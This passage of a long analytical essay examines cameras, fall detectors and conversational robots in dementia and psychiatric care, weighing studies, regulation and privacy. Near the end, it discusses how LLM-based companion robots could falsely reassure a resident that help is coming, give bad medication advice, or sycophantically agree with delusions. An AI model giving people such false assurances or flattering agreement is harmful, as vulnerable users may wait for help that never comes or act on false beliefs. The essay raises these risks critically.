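Inspections give a better idea of what happens when staff feel watched and expect consequences. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Hospitals didn't choose the dates, so the two groups of patients were very similar, which makes the study's design much stronger than that of most of the camera studies.

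Of patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 patients. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, where 5.93% died in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. When the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes.

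Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the improvement faded soon after the inspectors left. The researchers found no improvement in several things inspectors look for, so they suspect that staff were more vigilant in general. Hospital infections did not fall, nor did preventable pressure ulcers, the measure closest to neglect. A week may be too short to prevent many ulcers, so this is only weak evidence that neglect stayed the same.

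The study therefore shows that observation can improve care beyond a single task, but only slightly and briefly. Jena called an inspection "an enormous fire drill" for a hospital, and staff could hardly sustain that effort all year.

### Fall clips that nobody opened

The studies closest to dementia care come from SafelyYou, a Californian company whose cameras use software to detect when a resident is on the floor. The company works mainly in memory care, the American term for residential dementia care.

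*Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review* (Bayen, Jacquemot and colleagues, 2017) describes the first pilot, which placed 43 cameras in one Californian facility for three months in 2016. The cameras covered all the common areas and 10 of the 40 bedrooms, and managers could watch the previous 72 hours of video on a phone or tablet. For the first seven weeks they rarely did, because they had many other problems in running the facility and saw little value in the video.

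Then a camera recorded a resident lying on the floor without help for almost three hours during the day. The researchers told the managers, who watched the video and became interested in other falls. They moved furniture that residents might trip over, and at night staff began checking high-risk residents every hour instead of every two. The facility had averaged 12 falls a month in July and August, and it had 2 in September.

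That drop is large, but it comes from one month in one facility with no comparison group. One woman accounted for 10 of the 16 falls the cameras recorded, and at some point staff gave her a wheelchair, possibly for reasons unrelated to the video. If she simply fell less often, the total would have dropped a good deal whatever the managers did. The study ended too soon to show whether the improvement lasted. SafelyYou later listed an 80% reduction in falls at a 40-resident facility among its preliminary evidence, apparently referring to this pilot.

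The seven weeks are more informative than the drop. The managers could easily view the footage, but they didn't look until an outsider showed them a shocking clip. Staff had missed three falls, two of them at night. In all three the resident got up alone, so nobody would have known about the falls without the video. One of these residents had hit his head.

### How long residents waited on the floor

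A larger study measured how long people waited for help, which relates more directly to neglect. Bayen, Nickels and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*, followed 66 residents with dementia in six Californian facilities for ten months. The cameras were visible, and a sign on each filmed resident's door announced the recording. For the first two months, staff did not regularly see video clips of falls. They received the clips every week for the next four months, and in the last four they also got a phone call as soon as the software detected a fall.

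| Period | What staff received | Mean wait for staff | Median wait | Mean time on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2017 | No regular clips | 35.3 min | 7.6 min | 43.2 min |
| Jan–Apr 2018 | Weekly clips | 15.9 min | 2.4 min | 22.9 min |
| May–Aug 2018 | Live alerts | 7.0 min | 2.8 min | 13.6 min |

More than two thirds of the reduction in the mean wait came before the live alerts began, when staff only had the weekly clips, although the paper presents the result mainly as a success for the alerts. The median wait didn't improve once the alerts began. The alerts seem to have prevented the very long waits, which had reached three and a half hours. In the first period 8 of 26 fallers spent more than an hour on the floor, and in the last period none did.

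Bayen and colleagues think the clips helped because staff gradually made them part of their routine, perhaps by adding rounds for residents at high risk. That is plausible and fits the hand-washing result, but the evidence here is much weaker. The first period's averages rest on only 26 falls, so a few unusually long waits could have raised them a lot. There was no comparison group, some residents fell far more than others (one fell 49 times in ten months), and the researchers tested only the difference between the first and last periods.

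Staff knew about the cameras during the first period, when residents waited a long time for help. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because fear of being caught can't make a worker help a resident she hasn't heard fall. At most, it might have made her do her rounds on time.

### Emergency visits

Video of a fall can also help staff decide whether a resident needs to go to hospital. If nobody saw the fall and the resident can't say whether she hit her head, calling an ambulance is the safe choice. *Real-Time Video Detection of Falls in Dementia Care Facility* (Xiong, Bayen and colleagues, 2019) compared 55 residents whose falls staff could watch on video with the other residents of the same six facilities over three months. It reported an 80% reduction in emergency department visits, which SafelyYou (2019) called "staggering" in its press release.

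The 80% comes from comparing 7 visits in one group with 36 in the other, even though the second group was two and a half times as large. If both groups had visited at exactly the same rate per resident, the smaller one would have had about 14 visits, and this method would still have produced a 60% reduction. The result looks different when one allows for the size of the groups:

| Emergency department visits | With video | Without video | Reduction |
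|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7 | 36 | 81% |
| Per 100 falls | 8.4 | 24.5 | 66% |
| Per 100 residents | 12.7 | 26.1 | 51% |

Both of the lower figures are uncertain. Cameras pick up minor falls that staff would otherwise miss, and these rarely lead to a hospital visit, so the reduction per fall may be too large. The reduction per resident may be too small, since families who expected falls were probably keener to have a camera. A reduction of half, if real, would still be valuable, because a night in an emergency department can be very distressing for someone with dementia. But the paper doesn't report whether any resident who stayed at home was later found to be injured, and missing a fracture would itself be a failure of care.

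### Company funding and unfinished trials

All nine people who wrote the emergency-visit paper disclosed stock or stock options in SafelyYou. The US National Institute on Aging supported the work with a small-business grant. Several of the same people wrote the 2021 paper, which the trade publication McKnight's described as a commissioned study. These financial interests are a reason to want randomized trials, though they don't make the numbers wrong. Trials are especially needed because the headline figure doesn't account for the size of the groups.

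SafelyYou registered two such trials. In *Fall Detection and Prevention for Memory Care Through Real-time Artificial Intelligence*, it planned to assign 460 people to have cameras or go without. In *A Comprehensive Fall Prevention System for Memory Care*, it planned to compare active cameras with cameras that were installed but switched off, in 300 residents. The registry lists both trials as having unknown status and shows no results. SafelyYou last updated the second record in May 2022.

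The second trial is worth running. Staff would see a camera in every room, so any difference between the groups would come from what people did with the footage. A third group of rooms without cameras would show whether the sight of a camera alone changes care.

In May, NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *AI ceiling light reduces falls* (2026) announced the largest recent result, for the smart lamps in north-west England. Capstick and colleagues compared falls among the same 628 residents before and after the lamps began alerting staff, so the result isn't due to different people living in the rooms. After adjusting for the date, they still found a 32% reduction in falls.

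Lancaster University's *Independent Evaluation of the Nobi lamp pilot in Lancashire and South Cumbria* doesn't deal with regression to the mean. The health service chose homes with many ambulance call-outs and residents at high risk of falling. People chosen after a bad spell tend to do better later even without a lamp, and the recording-only period always came first. The same problem weakens the comparison of ambulance call-outs with homes that had no lamps. But residents generally become frailer over time, which would hide some of the benefit. The company supplied the data on falls, and some of the evaluators worked for the health service that paid for the lamps. According to the evaluation, few earlier studies of fall detectors had proper control groups.

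The lamps also introduced alerts and playback for staff at the same time, so the evaluation can't separate the effect of an alarm from that of feedback, which the Californian study could partly do. One manager's account shows how feedback might work. A woman kept getting bruises that nobody could explain. The lamp showed that she was regularly falling at night and getting herself back to bed, so the home turned on the night light and fitted a grab rail, and she fell much less.

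### Whether feedback could reduce neglect

The hand-washing study, with some support from the weekly fall clips, justifies the limited conclusion that staff change what they do when someone checks a defined task and tells them the result. In the intensive care unit, the door sensor showed when a worker should wash her hands, the sink showed where to look, and ten seconds later it was clear whether she had washed them. Reviewers looking for neglect rarely have such a clear moment to check.

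Even falls can be hard to identify on video. In *The Validity of Video Fall Detection for Assisted Living Residents with Dementia*, Jones, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained four researchers until they classified falls perfectly, then gave them 100 new clips of residents on the ground, 50 of which showed falls. The researchers recognised 41 of the falls. The difficult cases were residents sliding slowly from the bed to the floor. Reviewers would presumably disagree more about whether an aide had been too slow to comfort someone.

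Some parts of neglect, however, can be measured through defined tasks. A home could score how long residents wait after pressing the call button, or whether staff turned each resident who was due to be turned. Reviewers could again use sensors to find the relevant footage. The scores would be less precise than those for hand washing, because there are fewer events to count. Suppose 12 residents each need turning three times a night, and staff complete 85% of the 36 turns on average. Chance alone could easily move one night's score between 73% and 97%, so a weekly score would be fairer.

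Time is a bigger obstacle. Using hand gel takes seconds, so a worker who wants a better score can just do it. But if each turn takes two people ten minutes, the 36 turns use up 12 of the 16 hours that two night workers have between them, and a board in the hallway doesn't add staff. The Californian fall study may show the same problem. By the end, staff reached fallen residents much sooner, but the average time from their arrival until the resident was up again barely changed, from 7.8 minutes to 6.9. The first worker was often waiting for a colleague to help with the lifting.

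Scoring staff could also lead them to spend less time on work the home doesn't measure. A worker with a target for turning residents in bed might turn everyone on time but stop sitting with a resident who is frightened at night. None of these studies would have detected this change. In the 2017 pilot, Bayen and colleagues studied only falls, not how the cameras affected other behaviour.

That pilot did have a procedure for neglect found by accident. If a clip suggested abuse or neglect, a dementia nurse on the research team decided, before anyone deleted it, whether to tell the managers or adult protective services. SafelyYou's later system uploads video only when the software detects an event such as a fall. This protects residents' privacy better, but like the South Australian system, it would miss neglect that involves no such event.

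## Night cameras in Swedish nursing homes and video on psychiatric wards

The studies of falls and hand washing measured what staff did and didn't cover what it is like to sleep in front of a camera. Staff in some Swedish nursing homes use cameras to check on residents at night, but researchers there interviewed only the staff. Many English psychiatric wards have infrared cameras in patients' bedrooms. Most of these patients don't have dementia, but some have told an ombudsman, a public inquiry or the press what being watched is like.

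### Looking in without opening the door

For *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* (2023), Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson interviewed 16 employees of three nursing homes in a small Swedish municipality. Twelve worked nights, three worked days and one was a unit manager. About 50 people lived in the homes, most with cognitive impairment, and 44 had cameras in their rooms, installed with written consent. The interviews took place in late 2019, six months after the homes introduced the cameras.

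Staff on their night rounds usually woke residents at least three times. The door was noisy, or a worker's phone rang because of an alarm in another room. Some residents then couldn't get back to sleep and needed a sedative. With the cameras, a worker could look at the bed on a computer in the staff room and leave a sleeping resident alone.

The cameras also helped staff recognise false alerts. Residents at risk of falling had bed sensors, which could go off when a blanket or an arm slipped over the edge. One worker described checking several alarms on screen: "no, that was just the blanket, but there, Greta is up". The operators in South Australia couldn't do this because they had no picture. Each department normally had one person on duty at night. Colleagues elsewhere could now watch its residents while that person was busy, or come over when several alarms went off at once. This support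 from colleagues probably helps a resident waiting for help more than a camera that makes a lone worker afraid of being caught.

Staff thought that residents slept longer, were less anxious during the day and needed fewer sedatives. The manager expected them to need fewer incontinence pads too, because people who wake up tend to urinate. These effects are plausible, but Emilsson and colleagues measured none of them. They still write as if the drop in sedatives were established, though the homes' medication records could have shown whether sedative use fell.

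The technology often failed. Staff had two or three hours of training, then waited months for working cameras and forgot much of what they had learned. Some cameras froze or gave blurred pictures, and some connected so slowly that it was quicker to run to the room. The supplier offered no support at night. One worker said that even one night without the cameras made you notice how quickly you had got used to them. A home that replaces its rounds with cameras therefore needs enough staff to resume the rounds without warning when the cameras fail.

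### What staff couldn't see on the screen

Staff watching by camera can't smell a soiled bed, feel a fever or hear laboured breathing. Two of the Swedish workers warned that a resident could be lying in faeces without anyone seeing it on screen, and one of them had gone into rooms and found vomit.

Night cameras could therefore cause neglect. If a resident who can't call for help soils the bed at a random moment, then

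average wait = time between visits ÷ 2

If staff visit every two hours, a resident who needs help waits an hour on average. If they only look at the screen during an eight-hour night, she waits four hours on average, and every check may seem to show her sleeping peacefully. A light sleeper who can get to the toilet alone loses much less from camera checks alone and gains a night's sleep. The Swedish staff made this kind of distinction, checking some residents only by camera and visiting others.

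A better study could alternate weeks of camera checks with weeks of visits for the same residents. A wristband could record their sleep, and a moisture sensor in the pad could show how long they lay wet.

### Residents' views at second hand

Emilsson and colleagues didn't interview residents because many had cognitive impairment, which they acknowledge as a limitation. According to the staff, the cameras seemed to bother few residents. But a resident who doesn't complain may not know that the object on her wall is a camera. Someone had hung a cap over one camera because they felt monitored, and a staff member knew a very suspicious person in whose room a camera would be out of the question. Even a resident who understood and agreed to the camera may forget about it and later discover it in her room. The researchers therefore recommend assessing each resident continuously.

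Relatives' views can't reliably stand in for residents' own. Emilsson and colleagues cite earlier research in which families liked surveillance technology more than the older people themselves did, and the two groups disagreed most about webcams. Yet relatives are usually the ones who buy the cameras in American nursing homes, and in South Korea they often decide for a resident who can't. When researchers can't interview a resident, they could at least watch whether she covers the lens, for example, or starts undressing in the bathroom.

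### Three kinds of camera on psychiatric wards

For Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024), in *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review of inpatient mental health care, the researchers found 32 studies, 23 of them from the UK. They excluded dementia wards and nursing homes, so the results are only indirect evidence about dementia care. Two studies dealt with GPS trackers and two with wearable sensors. The other 28 covered three uses of cameras that are easy to confuse:

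| Technology | What it films | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| CCTV and other video monitoring | A fixed place, such as a corridor or lounge | 13 |
| Vision-based bedroom monitoring | A patient in the bedroom, with software that tracks movement and vital signs | 9 |
| Body-worn cameras | Whatever is in front of the employee wearing the camera | 6 |

Body-worn cameras can record rough restraint, but they are almost useless against neglect because staff wear them, and a neglected patient may be one whom nobody visits. CCTV in a corridor could show that nobody entered a room all night, but not whether the patient needed anything. A bedroom camera comes closest to showing an unmet need, but it is also the most intrusive of the three.

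The evidence is poor. Griffiths and colleagues rated 16 of the studies as low quality, 5 as medium and 11 as high. Nine studies disclosed conflicts of interest, such as a technology company funding the project or employing some of the researchers. One of the nine tested whether staff could safely observe patients from the nursing office with Oxevision, the best-known bedroom system. That study was rated low quality. It covered a single ward and didn't report how many patients took part.

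Across all the devices, the effects on self-harm, violence, quality of care and costs were weak or inconsistent. Patients, staff and carers had mixed views. Weak studies can miss both benefits and harms, so the review doesn't show that the cameras make no difference. But hospitals should have better evidence than this before they film people in bed.

More research has followed. *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Oxevision, links to a critique of a meta-analysis. According to its title, Oxevision had no statistically significant association with four of five measures of patient safety. That wouldn't rule out a benefit on those four.

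### Cameras in English bedrooms

Oxevision uses an infrared camera in the bedroom to monitor movement, pulse and breathing rate. Staff can also press a button to see 15 seconds of live video, according to Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026). Half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run the hospitals, have used it, according to figures reported in Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* puts current use at around 40% of trusts' inpatient services.

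The main argument for Oxevision, as in Sweden, is that staff can check on people at night without disturbing them. Staff have to check on inpatients at least once an hour, day and night, according to The Canary, a news site critical of the system. The site quotes Oxford Health, one of the trusts, telling patients that staff can use the system to check their breathing and pulse at night without coming in. The manufacturer, LIO Health, says Oxevision makes patients safer and saves staff time.

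The 15-second limit protects privacy less than it seems to. If staff used the full 15 seconds for every hourly check, they would see six minutes of video a day, but the limit doesn't restrict how often they look. The patient also doesn't know when they are looking, so if she wants to be sure that nobody sees her undress, she has to behave as if someone were always watching.

A former patient known as Miss B complained to the health service ombudsman about the trust that ran mental health services in Essex. She had been admitted in 2021 and found it distressing to feel constantly watched, according to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, an article on the doctors' site Doctors.net.uk. She said staff hadn't asked for her consent, had contradicted each other about whether the system was recording her, and had refused to turn it off. The ombudsman partly upheld her complaint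 in April 2026.

The Essex trust has admitted that staff relied on patients' "implicit consent" and that it should have done better. The BBC's *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reports that the trust now actively seeks consent. The Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026) reports that another trust's own review found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. That trust also found insufficient evidence that Oxevision achieved what it was meant to.

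These accounts show how hard it can be for patients to object to the cameras, though not how many patients mind them. Another patient told Novara Media that staff treated her as "unreasonably difficult" when the camera distressed her. On a psychiatric ward, staff can easily mistake a reasonable fear of being watched for a symptom. The same mistake could happen in dementia care, where a woman who says there is an eye on the wall might be describing the camera.

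### The guidance of 2025 and the Essex inquiry

In *Use of digital monitoring technology in mental health settings* (January 2025), the Royal College of Psychiatrists saw a possible role for the technology but opposed blanket use and asked for independent research. NHS England published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* on 7 February 2025. Under this guidance, which also covers older people's wards, staff should seek consent from every patient able to give it, decide case by case for the others, and never use a technology on a whole ward by default. Hospitals also shouldn't use it to make up for low staffing. If the evidence for a product is limited, NHS England wants an independent trial before any full rollout.

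Critics thought this was too weak. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, objected that the principles don't oblige trusts to do anything. Rethink Mental Illness, the charity that published *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), called in February 2025 for a pause until trusts could show that they were following the principles. That seems reasonable, since several trusts had installed the cameras before anyone told them how to ask for consent.

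England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, describes these systems as a therapeutic tool in its *Brief guide*, updated in August 2025. It says hospitals shouldn't use them like CCTV to protect patients from abuse or neglect, except in exceptional circumstances, such as corroborating an allegation against staff. This stops a hospital from justifying a camera as a way to measure breathing and then using it to police the ward. It also means that a camera pointed at a neglected patient all night may do nothing about the neglect, though clips of up to 15 seconds would be poor evidence of it anyway.

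The Lampard Inquiry, which is examining the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of Essex mental health services, is now considering bedroom monitoring. Campaigners told it that staff had relied on the cameras instead of checking in person and that some patients had died as a result. On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. The chair, Kate Lampard, had said she would make interim recommendations if she found a possible urgent risk to patients (Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*).

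A death in a room with a camera doesn't prove that the camera contributed to it. Patients also died on wards without cameras, and the maker says the system has helped staff respond to incidents. The inquiry would need to know whether staff skipped a visit because of the camera and whether that visit would have come in time to prevent the death. It may be able to answer the first question from the ward's observation records, if they show which checks staff made in person.

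Healthcare Inspectorate Wales is stricter about ordinary CCTV. It says that mental health services shouldn't use CCTV instead of observing patients in person, and it rules out live viewing except in specific circumstances set out in a service's registration.

### Ireland's stricter starting point

*Guidance on the Use of CCTV in Residential Care Settings* (August 2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, covers both nursing homes and psychiatric units. It sets an "extremely high" threshold for cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. A home must have a real and specific problem that it can't reasonably solve in a less intrusive way, for example with more staff. Wanting reassurance in case something happens isn't enough. South Korea's requirement of a camera in every bedroom would be very hard to justify under this test.

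The Commission also advises homes not to rely on consent as their legal basis for filming, because residents who depend on a home for their care can't easily refuse. Homes would usually need another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. The Irish advice is about the legal basis for handling personal data, while NHS England's emphasis on consent is mainly about agreeing to a form of care, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The Irish reasoning is convincing, though a home that doesn't need a resident's consent might not ask what she wants.

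In the Commission's view, data protection law doesn't apply to a live feed that nobody records, because no personal data is processed. Night cameras like the Swedish ones would therefore fall outside it if they stored nothing. This is a surprising gap in the guidance, because watching a resident in bed live is hardly less intrusive than recording them, and if a worker misuses the feed, there is no footage to prove it. The Commission does advise homes to tell people about live cameras and to restrict who can watch.

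The Mental Health Commission, which regulates Ireland's mental health services, helped develop the guidance and has its own code of practice on digital monitoring. *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* (Michael, 2026) reports that services will also have to explain why they use CCTV and review the technologies they already have. If the authorities publish the declarations, researchers will be able to see which homes use cameras, which is difficult to find out in most American states.

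### Is a visit less intrusive than a camera?

A resident in a filmed room has as much reason to feel watched as the staff the camera is meant to deter. Staff go home at the end of their shift, but she lives in the room, where they wash her and change her pads, and she can't get away from the camera if she can't get out of bed. If the camera also replaces the night visits, she may lose the only person who would have spoken to her before morning. The Swedish staff said that sometimes only another person's presence helped an anxious resident.

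Supporters of night cameras reply that visits intrude too. A worker who opens the door at 3 a.m. sees what a camera would show and may also wake the resident. Some Swedish residents took offence when staff came in, and one worker said she would rather have a camera than have people check on her three times a night.

This is a good argument against the view that a camera is always worse than a visit, but it doesn't address the loss of company. A resident can't ask a camera for water or tell it to go away, as she could a visitor, and she may not know when someone is looking.

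The case for cameras is therefore strongest for residents who wake easily, want a camera and need little help at night. The Swedish homes also set useful limits: the cameras didn't cover the toilet, a log showed who had watched and when, and each viewing lasted only a few minutes. Having to switch the cameras on every evening annoyed staff, but it presumably kept the cameras off while staff washed and dressed residents during the day. Newer systems use radar and show a dot or a stick figure, which would hide the resident's body but wouldn't give her anyone to talk to.

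Much also depends on how a home uses the time it saves. A night worker who skips three three-minute visits to each of 12 residents saves 108 minutes. She could spend that time with residents who are awake and frightened, or the home could use it to justify cutting the night shift. NHS England wants hospitals to test whether a technology frees up time and whether staff then spend that time with patients. A nursing home could do the same by recording how long staff spend in residents' rooms at night before and after it installs the cameras.

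## Conversational robots in dementia care and the records they keep

Companies sell conversational robots mainly to ease loneliness. If a resident asks for water, a robot can answer her, which a camera can't, but it can't fetch the water and may not alert anyone to her request. The conversation can leave a record, but whether anyone could use it to protect her depends on what the robot stores and who reads it.

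### Three robots in everyday use

Hyodol is a soft South Korean doll that resembles a grandchild. Its maker says around 14,500 are in use, according to Malay Mail (2026). Some belong to individuals, while others are on loan from governments or in nursing homes. Firstpost reports that the average user is 82 and that the doll asks health questions twice a day.

ElliQ, sold only in the United States, looks like a desk lamp beside a touch screen. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, designed it for people over 60 who live alone or spend most of the day alone, and says it isn't meant for people with severe cognitive impairment. The company's product page doesn't give the number in use. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Washington State began paying for ElliQ in 2026 through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

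Abi, made by Andromeda Robotics, is a humanoid robot about four feet (1.2 m) tall that sings, chats and blows bubbles in Australian nursing homes. In April 2026 the care provider mecwacare announced that it had placed 22 Abis in its homes in Victoria, which have more than 1,500 residents, or about 68 per robot. The newer model runs for seven hours on a charge, according to MassRobotics, so even if an Abi spent all that time visiting residents one at a time, each would get about six minutes a day. Its recordings will therefore miss nearly all of a resident's day. A Hyodol or an ElliQ stays with one person, but usually in a private home, where there may be no care staff to observe.

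### How speech becomes a reply and a record

Many conversational robots produce a reply in three steps. Software turns the person's speech into text. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of writing, composes an answer from that text, its instructions and often a profile of the user. Speech software then reads the answer aloud. Hyodol combines ChatGPT with scripts by the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, who based them on interviews with older people. Abi uses a mix of models, including voice-to-voice models, which can answer speech directly with speech. These can reply without a transcript, so there may be no transcript unless the company chooses to make one.

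| | Hyodol | ElliQ | Abi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | Private homes, some nursing homes | Private homes | Nursing homes |
| What the company may store | Health answers and movement data; audio and transcripts not reported | Conversations as text, audio or video; health information; usage logs | Profiles of residents; audio and transcripts not reported |
| Where | Not reported | Cloud | Profiles in the cloud |
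| How long | Not reported | At least 6 years after use ends | Not reported |
| Who can see it | Carers see movement data in an app; the rest not reported | Company, its contractors, approved carers and some others | Not reported; staff manage the robot through an app |

ElliQ has by far the most detailed public documentation. Under the *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025), Intuition Robotics keeps personal information for at least six years after someone stops using the robot, though it promises to delete most of it if the user withdraws consent. South Korean nursing homes must delete camera footage before it is 90 days old. Many ElliQ users in their eighties will die before the six years are up. Clara Xie, a doctoral student, is asking older people in Canada what should happen to a robot and its data after the user dies. "We don't know the answers," she told Sweatman (2026) in *Robot study gives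 seniors say in era of AI*.

The company's promises are hard to reconcile with its policy. It tells customers that only ElliQ itself has access to the information it collects, but the policy gives contractors access when their work requires it. The company also says it complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but according to the policy, HIPAA doesn't apply to the service, though the company tries to follow its rules. In its ethics code, the company promises to share data only with the user's "explicit and specific permission", but the policy allows it to give relevant health information to relatives or friends involved in the user's care without prior authorisation. These discrepancies don't show that the company misuses the data, but the policy is the better guide to what it may do, because customers accept the policy as part of the terms.

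According to the company, ElliQ records nothing when idle and listens only for its name. When it starts a conversation, it listens for a few seconds and turns the microphone off if nobody replies. This protects visitors' privacy, but a carer could also insult the user in front of ElliQ without the robot recording it.

Some robots record a score based on what a person says. ElliQ, for example, uses ordinary conversation to rate how well someone manages everyday tasks such as shopping, according to The Robot Report. A falling score could help a doctor notice a decline, but it could also mean that the home help has stopped coming, and the doctor can't tell which from the score alone.

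Abi's profiles raise a similar problem. Andromeda's founder, Grace Brown, says in Pulse 2.0's *Andromeda Robotics* that the robot stores earlier conversations, family details and the "emotional texture" of an exchange. A profile built to make the next chat pleasant might keep the name of a resident's daughter but omit the resident's remark that nobody came last night. Nursing homes choose whether to share data with Andromeda for training its models, but it is unclear from public accounts of Abi whether residents or families can read the profiles.

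Todaii, a Japanese-language news site for learners, reports that Kim says Hyodol's data are anonymised. This protects privacy, but nobody could use truly anonymous records to tell which user is in pain. The carer's app must work differently, since a carer has to know whose movements it shows.

### Trials with people who have dementia

The evidence that these conversations help is weak. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and robots for people with dementia or milder impairment and for their carers. Only eight were randomized trials, and no outcome in those trials had a low risk of bias. Eight of the 40 studies used language models or other generative AI, but none of these was a sufficiently large trial comparing it with usual care.

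The best result for cognition came from a South Korean trial of a robot called PIO in 66 people with mild to moderate dementia. Those who used it gained 3.9 points on a 30-point test, while the control group barely changed. Depression didn't fall significantly.

The most detailed recent study in private homes is Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Co-STAR*. Nine people with dementia, all able to consent, had a small robot for a week. It led 30-minute sessions of picture quizzes and proverbs, using sentences the researchers had prepared so that a language model couldn't say anything unexpected. The researchers collected no video and stored all the data in the participant's home.

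Participants completed 31 sessions, nearly half of those scheduled according to the paper, but the sessions took place on only 26 of the 63 days, and one man did three on the first day. The most common reason for a missed session was that no carer was available to help. A 98-year-old man who lived alone completed none. The robot may therefore go unused when a carer stops coming, so a gap in its log is worth checking. However, participants also missed sessions because of bad internet connections, visiting grandchildren and boredom.

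Several participants enjoyed the sessions, and four asked to keep the robot for longer. Others found it too scripted. One said he had expected it to react to what he said.

Language models make robots more responsive but less predictable. In *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture* (2026), Zhao, Lopez and colleagues tested a robot running OpenAI's GPT-4o in assisted living and memory care. Eleven people with mild impairment or early-stage dementia each talked with it once, for up to half an hour, about their own photographs. A researcher and the participant's carer were present.

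Participants rated the robot 4.7 out of 5 for attractiveness and 4.0 for usability. Carers' scores for emotional engagement were lower, averaging 3.7, and varied much more. Independent raters judged that 88% of the replies fitted the conversation in one version of the robot and 92% in the other. At about 17 exchanges per session, one or two replies in a typical session would not have fitted. Such errors are fairly harmless when the topic is a holiday photograph, but they would be worrying in a conversation about medication.

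The project saved recordings of the participants' speech, transcripts, snapshots of their faces, and the robot's replies. Zhao and colleagues say that no raw recordings left the site. But GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so the text of what participants said was presumably sent there.

A longer trial gave eight people with early-stage dementia a GPT-4 companion called MindTalker for about a month. According to Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, they liked the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversations, and stressed that it couldn't replace human contact. In another study, long-term care residents talked to a system for an average of under 3 minutes before the researchers added GPT-3.5 and almost 54 minutes afterwards. Chan and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence of engagement, not benefit. It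 isn't clear what the residents would otherwise have done with that time.

Care providers report good results from the robot Abi. Benetas (2024) found that 89% of residents in its trial thought the sessions were positive, and another provider reports positive reactions 74% of the time. These are the providers' own figures, and neither is specific to residents with dementia.

The language-model trials include almost no people with advanced dementia. Chan and colleagues think chatbots would probably be most useful at that stage for supporting carers.

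### False reassurance, bad advice and delusions

The trials mostly measured whether people used and liked the robots, so they provide little evidence about rarer harms. The best-known death of a cognitively impaired person linked to a chatbot involved Meta's software, not a care robot. The evidence for most of the harms below is indirect.

False reassurance is the risk closest to neglect. Suppose a woman tells a robot that she needs the toilet, and it replies that someone will be along soon. The robot may have no information about whether anyone is coming. If she believes it and stops pressing the call button, she waits longer, and the home's call records make its care look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues designed their robot to affirm what people say and validate their feelings, which suits a conversation about a wedding photograph. Their sessions didn't test how it would respond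 to someone who needed help.

There has been a little more testing for bad health advice, though on carers' questions rather than those of people with dementia. Omidi and colleagues report that professionals gave at least 4 out of 5 to 78% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 60 questions that carers had posted online. Current models are much better, but someone with dementia may be unable to check a doubtful answer as a carer can. She may also ask questions that medical knowledge can't answer, such as whether she has already taken her pills. If the robot wrongly guesses that she hasn't, she could take a double dose.

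Language models also tend to agree with the people who use them. Omidi and colleagues warn that this could reinforce delusions, but they don't report testing this in people with dementia. If a resident says the staff are poisoning her food, a robot that agrees might frighten her out of eating. If it tells her she is imagining things, it could upset her and dismiss a true complaint, for example about a sedative crushed into her porridge. It would be safer for the robot to ask her what happened and pass her answer to a person who can check.

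Contradicting people with dementia can hurt them too. After consulting carers and professionals, Akinrintoyo and Salomons wanted their robot to offer "connection rather than correction". When someone answered wrongly, the robot still gave the right answer, but encouraged them first. That is probably fine for a half-remembered proverb, but it is very different from telling a woman that her husband is dead when she has just asked what time he will be home.

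### Attachment and money

Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and lives alone near Seoul, said her Hyodol doll was better than her daughter because it was right next to her, while her daughter lived far away (Ma and Van Trieste, in *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*). A woman with dementia in the Co-STAR study talked to her robot in the morning and sometimes before bed. Calling either woman's use of a robot harmful would be presumptuous, because both lived alone and the robots gave them something they wanted.

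Taking a companion robot away may harm residents. In a Hong Kong trial with 103 nursing home residents with dementia, a robot called Kabochan reduced the distress that residents' psychiatric symptoms caused their carers. After the researchers removed the robots, the residents' symptoms got worse. Chan and colleagues see this pattern as a sign that the robot had helped. It also suggests that a home could harm residents by running a popular three-month pilot and then returning the robots.

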